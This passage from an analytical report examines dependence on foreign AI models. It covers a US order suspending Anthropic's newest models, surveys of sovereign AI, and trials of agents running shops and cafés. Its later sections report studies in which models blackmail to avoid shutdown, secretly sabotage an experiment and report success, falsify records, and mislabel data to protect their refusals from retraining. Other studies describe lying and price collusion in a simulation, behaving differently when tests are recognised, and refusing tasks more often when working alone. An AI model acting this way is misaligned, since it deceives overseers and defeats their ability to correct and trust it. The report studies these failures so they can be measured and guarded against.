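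The government has not set out its evidence. In the confidential letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global reports no findings from that analysis. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the decision was due to a danger specific to Fable 5, a general fear of such models, or distrust of the company.

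When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested their software on the original version therefore had a reason to test it again.

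Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and staff to help test them. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. According to Mayer Brown, the company described the arrangement as a "short-term step". At the July hearing, Kessler said developers now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take the voluntary route. Lutnick's letter may thus have made access to other companies' models conditional without any further order.

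### What users are known to have lost

Legion is one of the few named customers to have described how losing access affected them. It told the court that every day of the directive disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. It also called Fable 5 integral to building and running its platform. But Legion made these claims in a complaint, which is written to support its case, and the public had been able to use Fable 5 for little more than three days. Legion may have been planning around the model more than it already depended on it.

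More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test defences. Neither she nor the executives quantified the damage.

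The evidence from governments is even weaker. Axios reports that the loss of the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities, but names no ally and describes no operation that stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski relay a warning from the French president that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The warning is better evidence that governments were alarmed than that they were harmed. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, as saying that the episode had "woken everyone up". Gomez sells models that customers run on their own machines, so he benefits if they are worried.

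The withdrawal was less disruptive than it might have been because few organisations had probably rebuilt their work around a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Users of Mythos 5 were probably worse off than most users of Fable 5, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A security team that moved to Opus 4.8 could keep working but might miss flaws that Mythos 5 would have found.

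Switching to another model was not automatic either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised the law firm's readers to search for software that might call the suspended models indirectly, including software that adopts a provider's latest model by default, and to check whether a substitute met their validation procedures, data rules and promises to clients. If the invented benefits agency had set its agent to use the latest model, the agent could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost it on 12 June without anyone at the agency deciding on either change.

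### The Pentagon as the customer

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, a domestic supplier, wanted to limit what the government could do with its models. Wei and Shu describe an earlier partnership, in late 2024, with the data-analysis company Palantir that brought Anthropic's Claude models to intelligence and defence users. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for national security.

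The Pentagon later asked for a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance within the United States and the control of autonomous weapons. They failed to agree. Herrera and Nolan report that the Trump administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. The designation barred the armed forces from using the models, and defence contractors from using them in work on Pentagon contracts. Just Security dates the designation to February 2026.

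Anthropic challenged the designation. In June it was fighting the government in separate cases in federal courts in Washington and California, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. By then the government was no longer avoiding the company altogether as a supplier, since federal agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 1 July Bove described relations as an uneasy truce.

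Some observers suspected that the June directive continued this quarrel, because Lutnick had singled out Anthropic. A White House official told Axios that the two matters were completely unrelated. The public evidence is not enough to settle this, though Herrera and Nolan's sources say the contract dispute had deepened animosity towards the company among Trump's technology advisers.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that a state remains legally accountable for what its armed forces do. Wei and Shu argue that if a supplier's policy determines which operations commanders can plan with a model, the supplier dilutes the state's authority even though officers remain formally responsible. A contract for "any lawful purpose" would let legislators, courts and the chain of command set the limits.

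A supplier can reply that the law may permit uses for which its model is too unreliable, or that legislators wrote the rules on surveillance before a machine could read millions of messages. Wang's division of authority, in which the provider decides on releases and the deployer decides on particular actions, does not resolve this. Anthropic wanted to exclude whole categories of use, which falls between withholding a model from the Pentagon and approving individual operations.

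A new contract alone would also not have removed every limit. Wei and Shu point out that suppliers can build restrictions into a model's behaviour as well as into the terms of service. A model trained to refuse certain requests about targeting may keep refusing them even if a new contract allows them, until the supplier changes the model or the customer replaces it. Replacing it would achieve little if every leading supplier insisted on the same two exclusions.

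The Pentagon could do what few customers can: stop buying from Anthropic and also forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's models in their work for it. It still did not get the contract it wanted. A benefits agency in a state that depends on a foreign provider can cancel its own contract, but the provider may hardly notice.

The order to federal agencies also shows that an office can lose access to a model because of a decision by its own government, even when the supplier is domestic. A civilian office using Claude for correspondence would have had to stop because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance that did not involve it.

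### Cursor and a rival's takeover

Providers can also end access for commercial reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also develops AI models and competes with OpenAI. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, which would give Cursor about eleven weeks' notice. As of early October, that date had not yet arrived.

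Eleven weeks is enough time to test other models and warn customers, which nobody could do on the evening of 12 June. But programmers who rely on OpenAI's models through Cursor could lose them because of a takeover in which they had no say. The benefits agency could face the same problem if a competitor of the model's provider bought the software company that supplied its agent. The agency would have broken no rule and might not have a contract with the provider.

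### How fast and how often

The June directive gives organisations that depend on a model a realistic timescale for planning. Access was lost in an evening and took more than two weeks to restore. If the benefits agency had relied on Fable 5 alone, it would have been without the model for twelve working days, and at 2,200 claims a day its backlog would have reached 26,400. If it had moved its agent to Opus 4.8 within three working days, the backlog would have stopped at 6,600, so most of the damage would have depended on how quickly the agency could switch.

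Suppose an analyst counts one government-ordered worldwide withdrawal in three and a half years of commercial access to leading models, and assumes that such orders occur independently at a constant rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one order in 140 years to about 1.6 a year. At the low rate, an agency might reasonably keep no examiners in reserve, while the high rate would justify keeping dozens.

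The count may be too low, because is-informed letters are confidential and an order that cut off a handful of foreign customers might never become public. The rate may also change. Earlier government testing could prevent sudden withdrawals by catching problems before a release. But officials have now used this power once, and no court ruling in Legion's case prevents them from using it again.

A future directive could also be narrower. In June, American companies lost access to the models along with everyone else, and within two days their executives were asking for the ban to end. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Once providers can check nationality reliably, the US government will be able to cut off foreigners while American customers keep their access. Fewer people with influence in Washington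 would then have a reason to object.

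## Surveys of how far organisations and states depend on foreign models and agents

If the US government cut off only foreign users from American models, the harm to another state would depend on how much of its organisations' work relies on those models and how much of that work people or other models could take over. Researchers have mostly counted things that are easier to observe, such as national computing projects, companies that use AI, and the risks companies mention in public.

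### National AI projects and their foreign partners

In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an index of government-backed projects to build "sovereign AI", AI capability that a country controls itself. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Chavez (2026), who co-wrote the index, reports that the first edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. By August the total had reached 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). India has the most, with 11, and 40 per cent of the countries have only one.

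CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has material support from a government, explicitly aims to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, and involves a substantial investment in computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project, or $250,000 to a model or data project. The index excludes the United States and China.

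The index also leaves out contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI, so the invented benefits agency's contract with a foreign provider for its agent's model would not appear. A country could process all its benefit claims with American models and have no entries. Many entries may mean that a country is working hard to reduce its dependence, so the index is a better guide to attempts at independence than to dependence.

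CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index disclose at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those projects involve an American company. About half of all the projects therefore have a known American partner.

CNAS defines a partner as any organisation whose technology is critical to the project, even if that organisation has no agreement with the government. This definition groups together very different kinds of dependence.

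| Foreign partner | Example in the index | What an export ban could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia, in 45% of infrastructure projects | New chips and support, while installed chips keep working |
| Cloud operator | Oracle, in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | The running service |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Meta, in 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model | New versions, while downloaded copies keep working |

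A state that has already installed chips and downloaded a model would have years to respond to a ban, while a state that relies on a cloud run by a foreign company could lose the service within hours.

The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 per cent in April to 37 per cent in August. Governments may be choosing domestic suppliers more often, but some new projects may not have announced their suppliers yet. CNAS may also have missed some foreign partners. Its index entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model that a consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, lists only South Korean partners, even though Nvidia meets CNAS's definition of a partner. If CNAS also left Nvidia out of its totals, and did the same for similar projects, the 37 per cent is too high.

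CNAS also reports that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power needed for the most capable AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the index for this figure, but CNAS took it from a study published by the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025. The figure is based on where the machines are. American companies also own data centres abroad, so American law may reach a larger share of computing power than the share located in the United States.

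CNAS relies on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users compare models' answers, for its claim that companies in the two countries developed virtually all the top-ranked models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds advanced model development and large-scale computing concentrated in a small number of countries. Neither finding shows how many organisations need a top-ranked model. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the leading models, but CNAS reports that Ticino's version translates these documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. A state's dependence therefore varies by task.

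CNAS counts 21 projects training models from scratch. About two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other countries adapt a foreign open-weight model to their own language and data. Three-fifths of the foreign models they use are American, but Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in projects in six countries. Some dependent states may therefore come to rely on China instead of the United States, or on both.

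Spending is much more concentrated than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they overstate what governments have built.

### Companies that use AI and companies that run agents

Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Among American businesses of all sizes, it was 22 per cent. Most businesses are small, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the share of employees whose company uses AI.

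In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the result. The figure's closeness to the Census Bureau's 42 per cent is a coincidence, since the surveys cover different companies and use different questions.

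Neither survey measures how many decisions companies delegate. Suppose ten companies each make 1,000 decisions a day, and four of them use agents. The agents make none of the 10,000 decisions if they only draft letters, and 4,000 if the four companies have delegated every decision. In both cases, a survey that counts companies would report that 40 per cent of them use agents.

The Census Bureau's figures are even less useful for measuring foreign dependence, because American companies can buy leading models at home. A dependent state's statistical office would have to ask companies which provider's model they use, which tasks depend on it, and how long they could operate without it. AI companies' figures on how much of their own work they delegate to agents are more detailed, but these companies are unusual users because they build the models themselves.

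### Decisions without a person's approval

Financial supervisors have come closer to measuring how far firms delegate decisions to AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 British finance firms in 2024 for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The firms reported that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent involved fully autonomous decision-making. Third parties had supplied the systems for a third of the uses.

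This survey separates using AI from letting it decide, but it counts each use once, however many decisions it involves. Suppose a bank has 100 AI uses. In each of 98 uses, staff approve 100 decisions a day, while the other two are fraud filters that each accept or block 10,000 payments a day on their own. The filters are 2 per cent of the bank's uses but make 67 per cent of its AI-assisted decisions. Staff may also approve some of the other decisions without checking them.

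A third-party supplier may be domestic, so the survey does not measure foreign dependence either. It also predates most of the growth in agents that McKinsey reports, so the 2 per cent figure may be out of date.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet, responsible for ridding public procurement of corruption. Until then Diella had helped people obtain documents through the government's online portal. Albania's government had developed it with Microsoft, so a foreign company was involved from the start.

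Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass to Diella step by step, but the government did not explain at the time how people would oversee it. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal responsibility stayed with a person. Diella's real authority depends on whether it checks that bidders have submitted the right documents, scores their bids or chooses the winner. It also depends on who signs the contract and how often that person departs from Diella's proposal.

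Abu Dhabi plans to use AI across its whole administration. Oracle, which operates the government's new AI cloud, describes the goal as becoming the world's first "fully AI-native government by 2027". CNAS puts the project's budget at $3.54 billion and the number of Nvidia chips at more than 4,000. The consulting firm Deloitte, which is helping to build the system, promises that sensitive government data will stay in the emirate. This may protect the data, but it would not stop the US government from ordering Oracle to suspend the service. The term "AI-native" also does not specify which decisions officials will still make. The budget and chips are evidence of capacity, which could be used to advise officials or to replace them.

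### Expert estimates of lost agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm delegating decisions to AI could do, which a count of delegated decisions would not show. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's ratings and reasons. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

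One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", and 127 experts claimed expertise in it. The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It also mentions possible effects on individuals, such as feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities.

For each risk they knew about, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to rights and democracy on a comparable scale.

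Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity if nobody takes new measures. With practical measures, the experts on average gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm and only five other risks more than 10 per cent, so their average estimate for loss of agency was between 5 and 10 per cent.

That is high for an event of that scale, but the experts seem to have estimated different things. One linked severe harm to suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. Another feared that society would come to rely on millions of interacting agents and could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong. A third expected people to lose influence gradually and considered users mainly responsible. Only the last two concerns resemble an organisation's loss of control, so an average over all three is hard to apply to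 a benefits agency.

The scale of harm also has no category for losing control itself. Its ten categories include deaths, financial loss, civil rights and democratic norms. An agency whose officials approve an AI's mostly correct proposals without checking them does little harm that the experts could have rated, so a low rating would not show that people still make the decisions.

The panel may also have been more worried than other specialists. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and people who see AI as dangerous may have been more willing to do so. Participants rated only risks in their own fields, which they may consider especially serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

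Experts rated deployers' responsibility for addressing loss of human agency at 4.2 out of 5 on average. One expert who rated the developers of general-purpose models as primarily responsible argued that developers' design choices come first and determine how much autonomy users keep. The two views are compatible, since developers shape what an agent can do and deployers choose which decisions to give it.

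### What large companies disclose

Few large companies mention this risk in public. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, covers 539 documents from 200 listed companies, including an annual report from each. The sample consisted of the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model helped find and classify relevant passages, and human reviewers checked each classification.

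Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk, all of them in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and online services. Thirty-two of the 100 largest acknowledged no AI risk. None of the 100 smaller companies mentioned loss of agency. Saeri and colleagues therefore estimate that 0.4 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge this risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches 3.1 per cent.

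By contrast, 41 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. Companies may write more about discrimination because laws already forbid it and claimants can sue. If an agent refuses an application and an official approves the refusal without reading it, the applicant may never find out.

The share is low even though a company only had to recognise that the risk existed or was relevant, and did not have to describe its own exposure or any response. The risk concerns most of these companies, since 96 of the 100 largest use AI systems in their operations, products or services.

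If a company's public documents don't mention a risk, that is weak evidence that the company does nothing about it. A bank may require staff to approve every loan refusal and describe this as good customer service, without naming loss of agency as a risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Saeri and colleagues also invited companies to correct the record, and 16 of the 173 they reached responded.

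A company can acknowledge the risk by writing that people must remain in control of AI, even while its own staff approve hundreds of proposals a day without reading them. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. For loss of agency, a company could report how many decisions took effect without a person's approval and how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

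The sample contains no public bodies or armed forces, and it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they are not publicly listed. None of the 24 risks covers a provider or its government withdrawing a model. The closest risk is the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, and none of the 200 companies acknowledged it.

The researchers searched for documents in January and February 2026, months before the June directive, so few companies would have had reason to discuss a sudden loss of access. Annual reports for 2026 will be the first in which companies can describe what they lost in June and what they have done since.

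## Experiments in which AI agents run a business or hold an office role

Company reports contain little information about what an AI agent does once it controls money, staff or records. Researchers have therefore had agents run a shop or café or do an office job, either in the real world or in a simulation.

An agent in such a trial can fail through incompetence, which means making a bad decision within its mandate, or through disobedience, which means acting outside it. At the invented benefits agency, putting a valid claim in the wrong queue would be incompetence, and suspending a payment without authority would be disobedience. Better information and more checks reduce incompetence, while disobedience calls for tighter permissions and logs that the agent cannot alter. Disobedience in this sense can be unintentional, because an agent may overstep a limit that nobody has stated.

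### A small shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler.

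The agent was good at finding suppliers but bad at trading, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, even though one of them pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost the shop $2.40 and was priced at $3 would sell for $2.25. The agent announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

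All of these were bad decisions that the agent was authorised to make. Its behaviour became stranger on 31 March, when it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The agent might have been allowed to choose a new supplier, so limits on its permissions might not have stopped it from doing so on the basis of an invented conversation.

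Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and use a web browser. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the research requirement one of the most effective changes, but the company changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so their separate effects are unknown.

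Anthropic also added a supervising agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. The supervisor rejected more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

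People still had to step in. Anthropic had given the agent no means of payment, so a person checked every purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The shop agent also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and backed down when another employee pointed this out. In both cases, an employee who happened to be reading the conversation and knew the rule caught the mistake.

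The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, which made the test harder than ordinary trading but perhaps easier than dealing with professional fraudsters. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* later tried a similar system with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Anthropic concluded that a wide gap remained between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

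### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the agent received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. The lab uses human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a monitoring system compares the agent's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who can intervene.

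After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and using the AI models had cost about the same. If the revenue went into the same account as the budget, about $60,000 had been spent. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month plus the AI costs comes to about $57,500, which would leave an implausibly small $2,500 for all the stock and wages. Andon Labs probably paid some of the costs from other funds, in which case the shop's real loss was well above $40,000.

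The agent was an extremely lenient manager. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and gave no warning for any of 27 late arrivals. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. etailment adds that Andon Labs had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law. Its leniency was incompetence, and no employer could have authorised its breaches of labour law, but nothing in the reports suggests that it knowingly broke a rule.

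In August the shop became known for an AI manager's dismissal of a human worker. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that the agent had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Staff at Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. The agent recommended dismissal, which the staff reviewed and carried out. LobsterBlog, citing a report in *TIME*, writes that the agent had first recommended a formal warning and proposed dismissal only after a manager at the lab asked a leading question.

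If that account is right, the manager had the real authority and the agent gave the approval, the reverse of officials rubber-stamping an AI's proposals. An employer could use such an arrangement to present its own decision as the AI's. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said the dismissal was warranted under the shop's stated policy and that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He has also said the experiment shows why businesses should not give AI full control.

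The agent was still lenient when it ran on newer models. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and the agent logged "no issue".

Sceptics doubt that the shop is a serious experiment. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except to promote Andon Labs. The lab does choose what to publish, and there is no matching shop with a human manager for comparison. When someone asked for logs separating human from AI decisions, the agent replied in a blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, that it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input. The agent's own account is weaker evidence than the logs would be.

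Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. By the lab's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In the first months, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. The lab then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the agent cut its orders. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that model fees often equal or exceed the day's revenue. A human manager might also have failed with so few customers.

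### Honesty and profit in a simulated business

Researchers can repeat the same year of trading in a simulation. According to Epoch AI, an agent in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

In a competitive version of the simulation in July 2026, three models ran rival vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

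Whether the agents disobeyed depends on their instructions. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs has told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, and an agent that lies for profit is arguably following that instruction. In a real market the price agreements would usually be illegal, and customers would gain when a seller broke them. Suppliers who received false information would have a stronger complaint than the other sellers in those agreements.

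According to etailment, Petersson has said that more ruthless models earned more in Andon Labs' tests. A company that chose its agent by simulated profit alone might therefore select for dishonesty without intending to. To avoid this, it would need to score conduct separately and state in the agent's instructions which methods are prohibited.

### Agents that override people, and agents that obey too readily

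Disobedience is much clearer in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which put models to work in fictional organisations. The models had a strong goal or faced being shut down, and could respond harmfully, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Models from several developers did respond harmfully. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used it in none, according to a summary by the blog ice-ice-bear (2026).

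In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain both the behaviour and the improvement. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation fell back on its original training texts, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users who faced a dilemma, worked just as well.

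A model may score zero on the blackmail test because it was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model almost stopped blackmailing. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from the test, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, the agent works for an AI laboratory, and the project leader has overruled its objection to an experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It admitted the change only when asked directly.

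In another scenario, the founder of a failed company has paid himself $35,000 and asks the agent to remove the payment from the records before investors see them. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model and used another AI model to classify the results.

| Model | Overrode the laboratory openly | Overrode it secretly | Falsified the company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
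| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Lynch and colleagues use the term "harmful compliance" for an agent falsifying records at its user's request, which is neither incompetence nor disobedience. Sonnet 4.6 never falsified the records but often overrode the laboratory, while GPT-5.4 overrode it less often and usually helped the founder. An organisation that tests only whether an agent follows instructions could end up with one that helps a dishonest manager. Lynch and colleagues want the agent to refuse openly and do nothing more, but in one run GPT-5.5 warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

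They also tested a clerical task that resembles sorting benefit claims. A model read records in which another AI system had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and had to mark whether that system had complied, so the correct answer was always no. When the instructions said that "non-compliant" marks would help to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74 per cent of 90 attempts. When the instructions said that "compliant" marks would have that effect, it was wrong in 3 per cent. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors considerably. The benefits agency could run a similar check by submitting the same claims with different descriptions of what each queue means for the claimant.

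Critics can fairly object that these scenarios are contrived. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for failures and adjusted the details to particular models, so a low failure rate may mean only that they had not found the scenario in which that model would fail. They present the cases as early warnings of failures that developers can measure and guard against, and do not offer the rates as a ranking of models or a forecast.

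Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar, but there were too few runs to rule out a difference. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Twenty runs can show that a failure recurs, but they are too few to rule one out. If a model never sabotages the experiment in 20 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 16 per cent, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The newest Claude model in the table is Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has since followed it, so the rates for current models may be higher or lower.

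### A firm of agents compared with a single agent

Agents increasingly work in groups, with one assigning tasks to the others. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such groups with a single agent using the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents wrote a consultant's proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which an American regulator had acted against a company. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients should be treated for sepsis.

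With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups' consultancy proposals scored 0.55 higher than single agents' for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know the source of the proposals also judged the groups' work less ethical.

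The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent divided the work into narrow tasks, and ethical limits tended to disappear when it did not write them into those tasks. Agents that raised concerns had little effect because the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. The client had asked for profit and not authorised anything illegal, so the resulting proposals were closer to harmful compliance than to disobedience.

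With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in consultancy shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05, but the business advantage also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. The ethics gap also almost disappeared in the sepsis task but stayed the same in the news task. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that good conduct by a single agent does not guarantee good conduct by a group, and they recommend testing the group itself.

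Adding a reviewer did not solve the problem. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed software that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The reviewer had written a more balanced version itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve work that passed.

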